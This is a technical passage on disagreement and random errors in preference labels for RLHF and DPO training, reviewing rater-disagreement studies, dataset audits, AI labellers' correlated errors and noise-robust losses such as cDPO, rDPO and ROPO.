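In the Reddit project, taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the comparisons with enough shared labels. If the same share of people were in the minority on every pair, whether through error or taste, the formula predicts a rise to about 78%. If all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs, voting would not have helped. A majority of labellers therefore favoured one answer on many of the disputed pairs, but error and minority taste would explain this equally well. Asking the same person again would help to separate the two, since a careless slip is less likely to recur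 than a settled taste.

Discussion raised agreement more than voting did. Researchers who talked the comparisons over reached about 95% agreement. This suggests much of their earlier disagreement came from details one of them had missed or criteria they had applied differently, although colleagues who discuss an answer may also defer to one another. They could check a summary against its source text, and the project defined a good summary as one the researchers themselves judged to be good. Open conversation often has no such standard.

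### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements between annotators in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and its annotators said which response they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and its annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs that had only ties and slight preferences.

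By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. These disagreements are harder to explain by indifference, because an annotator with no preference has little reason to report a strong one.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

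| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
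| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model listed factors to consider in 356 words, and another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Either answer could suit a user. An example of an open prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database server). One response described the server in the first person, while the other began to imitate its command line.

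Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that over 75% of it is influenced by factors such as length, complexity or unclear prompts. Their evidence shows only that these factors could explain the disagreement, because they inferred the causes from reading the pairs and did not ask the annotators. An annotator could have clicked the wrong button on a pair whose responses also differed in length. The bottom row of the table counts pairs in which a response contained an error that annotators may have missed or weighed differently, so it does not estimate how often annotators were wrong. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

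The taxonomy makes it implausible that all the disagreements are random mistakes, since random mistakes would be unlikely to cluster around length, format and refusals.

#### How trained models treat contested pairs

When several raters have labelled a pair, developers often train on the majority vote. If three of four raters preferred response A, the pair is then treated as unanimous, so DPO's loss keeps pushing for a wider gap in implicit reward between the two responses.

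Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on reward models, which use the same Bradley-Terry loss. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. The model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on which was better. The gap was still 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 points when most raters considered the pair tied.

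Keeping every rater's label did not solve the problem on MultiPref. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all labels, rather than majority labels, was less decisive overall. The average probability it gave to the response it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where raters agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 where most saw a tie. But its score gaps still carried no useful information about which pairs were contested. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, and guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all of them.

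The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average. It treats the reward of each response as a normal distribution and fits the difference between two rewards to the full set of annotators' answers. A difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 points counts as a significant preference. This raised AUROC for detecting contested pairs to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 without making the model worse at predicting preferences. A second version, which predicts the whole distribution of scores from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These gains still leave many contested pairs undetected. A developer using DPO could train such a model to screen a dataset, but this would bring back a reward model.

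### Noise, signal or an end in itself

Researchers disagree about what to do with contested labels. The older view is that each item has one correct "gold" label and that disagreement is noise to remove. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) traces how language researchers moved away from this view as their tasks changed from labelling parts of speech to judging hate speech or humour. The paper separates annotation errors, such as misreading the instructions, from human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity or differences in outlook. Many researchers now use that variation to improve models. Xu and colleagues also want developers to preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it represents the plurality of human values.

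They propose that developers publish each annotator's labels instead of a single consensus, as HelpSteer2's developers have since done, and collect ratings and written comments alongside pairwise choices. When a system has to give one answer, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and record dissenting opinions.

Treating disagreement as noise is most justified when the task has a correct answer. If two raters disagree about whether a summary contradicts the original post, at least one is wrong, and keeping both labels to reflect different views would teach the policy that contradictions are sometimes fine. Neither rater has to be wrong when they disagree about whether 53 words or 356 is better. But a single pair can contain both kinds of difference, and the label applies to the pair as a whole. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling variation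 from error remains a practical challenge.

### Audits that look for wrong labels

Several teams have tried to count labels that are simply wrong. Each needs some standard of correctness, and the results depend on it.

To check the labels in Anthropic's dataset, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on its pairs, each in a different random order. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected response. The average was negative for about 25% of training pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had been trained on the opposite label. Some other averages were very close to zero. In one such pair, both responses to a request for a running routine just asked the user what kind they wanted.

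GPT-4 labeled the validation set as a check. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest averages did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping those labels improved the models.

This is good evidence that the flagged labels run against the pattern in the rest of the data, but it is less clear whether they are mistakes. If most raters in a dataset prefer long answers, ten models that have learned the majority preference will also flag the label of a careful rater who prefers short ones. GPT-4 provides a second check, but it may favour the same answers as the majority, and people did not relabel the pairs for this check. The 25% also matches the error rate implied by 63% agreement,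 but both methods count minority preferences as errors, so the match does not show that either is right.

#### Checking labels against principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with 21 written principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful. They asked GPT-4o which of two responses followed each principle better. If at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, they called it a consensus and checked whether the human label went against it.

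In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, the human label opposed the consensus in 28.9% of such cases. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, the rates were 14.4% for general preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. The method excludes pairs on which principles conflict, where a reasonable rater could prefer either response, so its results are harder to attribute to differences in priorities.

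But GPT-4o decided what each principle implied, so its own choices could be expected to agree with the consensus, and they contradicted it less than 1% of the time. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. The principles also came from a separate project, and Anthropic had largely let its crowd workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so a label can break one of the 21 principles and still follow the instructions the rater received.

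Comparing human labels with the reward models trained on them helps separate random from systematic disagreement. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's labels opposed the consensus in 21.8% and 22.9% of cases, less often than the labels themselves did. Training would produce a drop like this if some of the raters' departures from the principles were random, because it would average some of them out. Most of the disagreement remained, so either the raters shared a view of harmlessness that differed from GPT-4o's reading, or the models added errors of their own.

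#### Different detectors, different totals

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports a much higher figure for Anthropic's data, flagging 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%. Its estimates for other public datasets run from minor discrepancies to nearly 50%. Every auditor of Anthropic's dataset sees the same labels, so the difference between 25% and 39% must come from the methods. The paper also argues that errors concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts. People have the most room for legitimate disagreement on those prompts, so that is where an automatic detector is most likely to confuse errors with differences in taste.

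If removing flagged pairs improves results, that is indirect evidence that the labels were bad. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted Anthropic's pairs by how robust they appeared and found that RLHF worked better with a reward model trained only on the robust ones. Stiennon and colleagues instead filtered comparisons of Reddit summaries by raters' confidence and track record, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them, and dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. These results suggest that a label from a doubtful source can still carry information.

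### More raters, better raters or AI raters

Having several raters label each pair reduces independent mistakes, as the rise from 72% to 77% in the Reddit project shows. It also multiplies the cost, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. But a developer who wants to know which pairs are contested needs a second label on at least a sample.

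Expertise did little to raise agreement in these studies. The OpenAI researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the PhD students in TaP between 77% and 80%. The students all had research interests in computer science, but the questions came from 724 university subjects, so the students were educated laypeople on most of them. Specialists would presumably catch more factual errors, but they have no special authority over how long an answer should be.

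AI labels look much more consistent than human ones. Jin and colleagues had the three students and six language models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, label 300 pairs. Any two models agreed on between 89.6% and 96.0% of the pairs. The models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and sometimes more often. One student agreed with DeepSeek V2.5 on 90% of pairs but with the other two students on only 79% and 80%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences.

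Part of the difference comes from the procedure. The models scored each response for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored it again with the order reversed, and the researchers averaged the results. The students made one overall choice and could declare a tie, which averaged scores rarely produce. Many pairs were probably also easy to judge, because the responses came from 65 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters.

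#### Why agreement is not validity

High agreement shows that raters apply the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. Language models used as raters are likely to share a standard because they learn from overlapping text and often from each other's output.

Suppose two models share a blind spot that makes both choose the wrong response on the same 15% of pairs. Each also departs from this shared pattern at random 2% of the time. They will agree on 96% of pairs while each gets about 16% wrong. Two people who each err 16% of the time, but independently, agree on only 73%. Judged by agreement, the models look far more reliable, although their error rate is the same. A majority vote would also correct more of the human errors, cutting the error rate from 16% to about 7% with three such people but only to about 15% with three such models.

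Agreement can rise without any rater learning anything. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), researchers ran ChatGPT twice on the same text-classification items. The two sets of labels matched 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token, so lowering it makes a model repeat its answers more often, including wrong ones. Trained human annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. Across the tasks, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.36, with accuracy measured by how often labels matched those of the trained annotators.

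Some AI labels are plainly wrong. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, found an example in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. The prompt asked who sings a certain song in the film *Overboard* and requested a short answer. The correct response, "LaVern Baker", scored 2.75, while one that named Cher and then drifted into other questions scored 3.25.

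Lee and colleagues found this case by using cosine similarity to compare GPT-4's scores with each response's similarity to a reference answer written by GPT-4o. Cosine similarity is not very sensitive to how the responses are ranked. Its value in this example is about 0.67, and it would have risen only to 0.74 if GPT-4 had ranked the four responses perfectly. It mostly reflects whether one response is much closer to the reference than the others. Replacing the flagged labels raised the win rate on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO, but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO.

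Disagreement rates also vary by model. In the audit by Buyl and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices went against the consensus of principles in 9.3% of cases in Anthropic's data, and DeepSeek-V3's did in 15.6%. The rate for a version of Llama 3 8B was 66.1%, which is higher than random guessing would produce.

An AI judge chooses consistently between responses that divide human raters, so its labels don't show the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge given a widely used prompt chose a winner for 73.1% of MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed, and for 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. When raters were divided between a response that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. Given an ambiguous prompt, it scored responses that covered several readings at 8.48 out of 10 on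 average, against 6.94 for those that asked the user what they meant. A dataset labelled this way would have near-perfect agreement and would teach a policy to answer ambiguous prompts rather than ask for clarification, regardless of what users wanted.

Developers accept the risk because it saves money. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of \$0.67 per human preference label and put the cost of scoring a sample against a GPT-4o reference at about half a cent.

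Annotators can also miss the same flaw. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project in which the labellers rated the model's summaries highly while the researchers considered them fairly poor. Those labellers tended to prefer summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the model had learned to copy. The researchers found the problem by reading the summaries themselves.

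## What random label errors do to the policy

A rater who knows which answer is better can still click on the wrong one. These slips favour no particular kind of answer, so they should partly cancel out in a large dataset. Researchers usually model them as label noise, where every label has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, whatever the prompt, the responses or the rater. How much they harm a policy trained with DPO depends mainly on how many labels each pair of responses has.

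### Many labels for each pair

Suppose every pair has so many labels that a developer could read off the exact share of raters who prefer each response. If a share $P$ truly prefers the first response, flips change the observed share to

$$\tilde P = P(1-e) + (1-P)e = P + (1-2P)e.$$

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss reproduces the noisy preference probability $\tilde P$ instead of the true probability $P$. With $P = 0.9$ and a label error rate of $e = 0.2$, the policy behaves as if 74% of raters preferred the first response. The gap in implicit reward between the two responses falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$.

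| True share who prefer the better response | Gap with clean labels | Observed share with 20% flips | Gap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The formula can also be written as $\tilde P - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(P - \tfrac12)$. As long as $e$ is below one half, the majority still favors the same answer, but by a smaller margin. Strong preferences lose the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference looks like an 80% majority, so no gap can exceed $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A pair with one dangerous answer then becomes hard to tell from a pair with one slightly clumsy answer.

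The effect on the policy's behaviour may still be small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that favours neither response, a 90% preference leads to odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 for the better response, and flipping 20% of the labels reduces them to about 35,000 to 1. The policy almost never produces the worse response in either case. In this ideal case, random flips act much like a larger $\beta$, keeping the policy closer to the reference without moving it in a wrong direction.

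### One label for each pair

Most pairs in real datasets have a single label, which DPO treats as certain, so the point Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made about unanimous labels applies to each of these pairs. The loss, $-\log \sigma(u)$, keeps falling as the gap $u$ in implicit reward widens, however large $\beta$ is. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also attributes DPO's over-optimisation to this push towards an infinite gap. If the label is wrong, the loss is lowest when the policy never produces the better response.

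A real network does not fit every label at once, because all pairs share its parameters. Suppose every pair differs in one quality that all raters value, and 20% of the labels are flipped. While the network can only apply a common rule, the gap in favour of the better response settles at 1.39. At that point DPO gives each correctly labelled pair a weight of 0.2 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.8, so the flipped fifth of the data has the same total weight as the other four fifths. The average loss is then 0.50. To reduce it further, the network has to use details that identify individual pairs to memorise which labels are flipped.

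Results from longer training fit this account. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on comparisons of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the model's summaries with the chosen ones in the dataset. Without added flips, a second pass through the data raised DPO's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the win rate fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three.

IPO's squared loss is lowest at a finite gap, which is one for a single label in the unified form. If each pair has many labels and 90% of them favour the same response, randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces the best gap from 0.8 to 0.48. A finite gap can still mean a large change in behaviour. At $\beta = 0.1$, memorising one flipped label multiplies the odds of the worse response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In the original version of IPO, whose target is half as large, the factor is $e^5$,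 or about 148.

In practice, IPO has not consistently handled label errors better than DPO. When Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in the Reddit task, IPO had a higher win rate than DPO with Llama 2 7B (51.6% versus 35.2%) but a lower one with Mistral 7B (45.2% versus 49.6%).

### What happened when researchers flipped labels

Measuring the damage from flipped labels requires knowing the right label for each pair. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They fine-tuned the 770-million-parameter T5-Large on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. The fine-tuned model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. The reward model labelled the pairs, and they corrupted between 5% and 50%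 of the labels before training with DPO. The reward model then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting model.

Until 30% of the labels were flipped, each additional ten percentage points of flipped labels reduced the win rate by less than ten points. Beyond 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting point with 45% of the labels wrong, but lost to it at 50%, when the labels contained no information. Random labels can make a model worse because DPO keeps widening the gap in likelihood between the two responses even when the choice of which to prefer is arbitrary.

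The researchers also tried noise that was more common on close comparisons, as human hesitation might be, and noise in the scores of an imperfect reward model. Both did similar harm to random flips at the same rate. Raising $\beta$ did not help and sometimes hurt. A larger $\beta$ slows the policy's movement on correct and flipped labels alike. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help either.

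*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) helps explain why the damage accelerates as the fraction of flipped labels, $e$, rises. Under its assumptions, a method that corrects for flips needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A dataset with more pairs than it needs can therefore absorb moderate noise with little harm, but hardly any dataset is large enough to absorb 45% flips.

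Results from other experiments differ on how sensitive DPO is to random label errors. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on about 60,000 pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, labelled the pairs and judged the results. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained Pythia 2.8B on about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge for win rates and a separate classifier, MD-Judge, to measure how often the model's responses were unsafe. The table compares both papers' results for plain DPO with those of Liang and colleagues.

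| Source | Model and data | Measure | No added flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 90.6% | 86.2% | | 82.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Reddit summaries | Win rate | 63.0% | 56.8% | | 49.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Reddit summaries | Win rate | 56.8% | 42.4% | | 35.2% |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* | PaLM 2-XS, everyday plans | Win rate | 83.2% | 81.5% | 79.6% | |
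| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, safety | Win rate | 44.2% | 43.2% | 41.8% | |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, safety | Unsafe responses | 57.1% | 66.3% | 69.1% | |

On the everyday plans, DPO's win rate was still 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped, and it fell only about three and a half points as the flip rate rose to 30%. On Reddit summaries, Llama 2 7B lost over 14 points with 20% of labels flipped.

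Part of the difference comes from errors already in the data. When random flips are added to existing errors, the factors $(1-2e)$ multiply. If a quarter of the human labels on Reddit summaries already disagree with the judge, flipping another 20% at random brings the total to 35%, and flipping 40% brings it to 45%, where damage increases steeply. PaLM 2-L both labelled and judged the plans, so that experiment started with almost no disagreement and stayed in the flat part of the curve. The same may be true of UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did both.

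The plans were also easy to tell apart. Each pair contained one plan written by a human and one by PaLM 2-L, and after training, DPO's implicit reward agreed with 94% of the labels on test pairs of this kind. When a simple rule predicts nearly all the correct labels, a network can learn that rule even if many of the training labels are wrong.

The apparent harm from flipped labels also depends on the measure. On the safety data, win rate alone would have made the flips look nearly harmless, because DPO with the original labels had raised it only from 40.2% to 44.2%, which left little gain to lose. Over the same range of noise, the share of unsafe responses rose by 12 points, almost reaching the untrained model's 73.3%.

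### Losses that allow for flips

If developers have an estimate $\varepsilon$ of the flip rate, they can build it into the loss. Write $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for DPO's loss on a pair as labelled, so that $\ell(-u)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u).$$

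Label smoothing, an older technique from classification, treats each label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of certainly right. Even a single label therefore gives a finite target of $u = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased. They propose robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

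$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

A pair whose correct label would give a loss of $\ell(u)$ has that label with probability $1-e$, and the expression then applies as written. With probability $e$ the label is flipped, which swaps $u$ and $-u$. If $\varepsilon = e$, averaging the two cases cancels the $\ell(-u)$ terms and leaves exactly $\ell(u)$, so the expected loss is the one DPO would have had with clean labels. The method assumes that flips are random, that $e$ is the same for every pair and below one half, and that the developer knows $e$.

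The next table shows each loss applied to the earlier example, in which 90% of raters prefer the better response and 20% of labels are flipped. The correct gap for DPO is 2.20.

| Loss ($\varepsilon = 0.2$) | Best gap with many labels per pair | Best gap with one label per pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | Infinite |
| cDPO | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 2.20 | Infinite |
| IPO | 0.48 | 1 |

With many labels per pair, flips shrink the gap, and cDPO shrinks it further. With one label, cDPO keeps the gap from growing without limit. rDPO exactly recovers the true preference when pairs have many labels, but its loss on a single label falls without limit as the gap widens, because the subtracted term keeps growing. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO gives every pair DPO's gradient weight plus a constant, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the constant is 2, whereas DPO's weight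 never exceeds 1 and fades as the gap grows. The correction therefore relies on similar pairs to outweigh a flipped label before the network can memorise it. Their proof limits the size of the network's parameters, which rules out an infinite gap.

#### Tests of the two corrections

The researchers tested their own method, rDPO, by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipped 40% of 10,000 labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, the average was 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. The test suited rDPO because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed pairs with similar rewards.

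PPO with a reward model trained on the same flipped labels reached 0.78, so the separate reward model gave no extra protection from random errors. Applying the paper's correction to the reward model raised the result to 0.94.

rDPO's gains are smaller on harder tasks. With 30% flips on the safety data, its win rate was 43.0%, compared with 41.8% for DPO. Part of its advantage may also be unrelated to noise. When Liu, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the same data without adding flips, rDPO won 82.1% of comparisons and DPO won 69.2%. The original labels contain some errors, which rDPO may have corrected for, but its larger weights also make each update stronger, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

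cDPO often did worse than making no correction. Its win rate on the everyday plans with 30% flips was 70.6%, nine points below DPO's. Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback with 40% flips reached 58.9% with cDPO and 82.7% with DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* attributes such results to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good text. In its tests cDPO was the best of three methods at predicting which plan a rater would prefer, and the worst at producing plans.

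Its alternative starts from soft labels, which give a probability $\hat p$ that the first response is better. It multiplies the gap by $2\hat p - 1$ before the gap enters the loss. A pair with $\hat p = 0.95$ keeps 90% of its gap, while a near tie with $\hat p = 0.55$ keeps 10% and has little influence. cDPO would instead train the policy towards an even split on the near tie. With 30% flips, the method reached 81.1% on the plans, 1.5 points above DPO. The soft labels came from an AI rater's probabilities, and human datasets with one choice per pair do not contain such labels.

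#### Trusting the pattern over the label

Other methods need no estimate of the noise rate. They reduce the influence of pairs that contradict what the policy has already learned, whereas DPO's weight, $\sigma(-u)$, gives those pairs more influence. ROPO adds the term $\sigma(-u)$ to the loss, with a coefficient $\alpha$ times that of the DPO part. Under the added term alone, the best policy is completely certain of whichever response the majority prefers, and this stays true as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. With the recommended $\alpha = 14$, a strongly contradicted label gets about a quarter of the maximum weight.

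The drawback, as with SLiC's hinge loss, is that the size of the majority no longer affects the policy. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss, whose softer target may avoid discrimination against minorities.

Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, limits the effect of outliers by optimising a cautious, distributionally robust objective over the distribution of preferences. CompassDPO works within each batch of training pairs. After the first 30% of training, it mixes in the reversed loss for the few pairs that contradict the policy most. It then lowers losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way to that level. Liu, Yang and colleagues keep these pairs because a high loss may belong to a difficult pair with a correct label.

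With 30% of the labels in the safety data flipped, CompassDPO had a win rate of 55.1%, Dr. DPO 52.9% and plain DPO 41.8%. CompassDPO already led without added flips, when the win rates were 59.9%, 57.4% and 44.2%. Its win rate fell by 4.8 points with the added noise and DPO's by only 2.4, so the win rates are not evidence that CompassDPO degrades more slowly than DPO. The rate of unsafe responses is somewhat better evidence for this, since it rose by 9 points for CompassDPO and 12 for DPO.

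### When the noise rate is wrong or uneven

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, and audits of Anthropic's conversations gave figures as far apart as 25% and 39%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which means testing several values on pairs kept out of training.

With many labels per pair, rDPO aims for a preference of

$$\frac{\tilde P - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

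In the running example $\tilde P$ is 0.74. The correct setting, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, recovers 0.9. If the developer assumes 10% flips, the target is 0.8, which is still an improvement on DPO. If the developer assumes 30%, the target is 1.1, which is impossible for a probability, so the loss pushes the gap towards infinity. Overestimating the noise is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, at least for clear preferences.

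An uneven error rate causes a different failure. Suppose raters mislabel 5% of easy pairs but 80% of difficult pairs, which make up a fifth of the dataset. The average error rate is still 20%. For an easy pair that 90% of informed raters would judge the same way, the observed share is 0.86, and the rDPO target with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is 1.1. For a difficult pair with the same level of agreement, the observed share is 0.26, so the majority label is wrong. DPO would learn a gap of 1.05 in favour of the worse response, and rDPO would roughly double it to 2.20. The correction assumes that label errors have reduced the majority's lead without reversing it, so here it strengthens the error.

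A loss that relies on the learned pattern has the same weakness, because that pattern is wrong in the difficult category. Strictly, an 80% error rate is a systematic error rather than random noise.

### Dropping or reversing suspect labels

A developer can also try to find the bad labels instead of changing the loss. Developers commonly suspect the pairs with the highest loss partway through training, since a flipped label conflicts with what the network has learned from the others. This works poorly with DPO's loss when preferences are weak. Liang and colleagues calculate that if 60% of raters prefer the better response and 30% of labels are flipped, the policy's predicted probabilities must be within four percentage points of their final values before a flipped pair is sure to have a higher loss than a correct one. In their experiment with Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries, flipped pairs made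 up about 34% of the fifth of pairs with the highest DPO loss, and 60% when they used ROPO's loss.

Whether to drop suspect pairs or reverse their labels depends on this hit rate. In this example, 20 of 100 pairs have flipped labels, and 20 pairs are flagged. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many clean pairs the remaining pairs are worth, multiplying their number by $(1-2e)^2$, from the result by Chowdhury and colleagues.

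| Action | Hit rate among flagged pairs | Pairs left | Flipped labels left | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 20% | 36 |
| Drop | 60% | 80 | 10% | 51 |
| Reverse | 60% | 100 | 16% | 46 |
| Drop | 34% | 80 | 16.5% | 36 |
| Reverse | 34% | 100 | 26% | 22 |

Reversing flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Dropping them is safer, but with DPO's own loss as the detector, dropping would gain nothing by this measure because the smaller dataset cancels out the benefit of cleaner labels. If the detector is very accurate, reversing is better because it keeps every pair. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' audit, in which reversing the most suspect labels improved the reward models.

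The measure also treats all pairs as equally useful, though the dropped ones probably aren't. A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong, because the question is hard, or because a careful rater noticed something that most others missed. Filtering by loss removes all three kinds. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to teach a model not to discriminate between job applicants. If the label on its responses is wrong, the filter discards the prompt along with the label, and the policy may lose its only training example on the subject.

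As a remedy, Liang and colleagues have the policy write new responses to the discarded prompts and label these as worse than the original ones. The new labels are guesses too, since the policy's response may well be better than two poor originals. In an ablation with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, ROPO's loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The change of loss contributed twice as much as filtering in this test, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component.

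Gao, Alon and Metzler report that a filter based on confidence clearly helped with some types of noise. According to Liang and colleagues, it did not help with purely random flips. This would be expected if low confidence mainly indicates that two responses are close in quality. Hesitant raters make more mistakes on close pairs, so removing those pairs removes many of their errors, but random flips are just as common on clear pairs.

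### How much noise training can absorb

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, look for conditions under which a policy trained on flipped labels still ranks new pairs correctly. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC for a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still near its starting value. It therefore avoids the infinite gaps that appear when the loss reaches its minimum.

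They simplify the problem to prompts of two kinds, which call for opposite one-token answers. The network turns each prompt into a vector with $d$ dimensions, and the vectors of each kind cluster around their own direction. A number $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. If the two directions are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is at most

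$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{for}\quad e \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $c$ is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the first expression, so the guarantee is equally strong at every noise level up to the threshold. For $d = 4096$, as in some Llama models, the exponential is about 0.002 when $\gamma = 1/8$ and vanishingly small when $\gamma = 1/2$. More data move the threshold closer to 50%. If the clusters are loose, the number of pairs must grow at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2e)^2\big)$, which contains the same factor as the data requirement for rDPO. As $e$ approaches one half, the error rate climbs to 50% in a nearly straight line.

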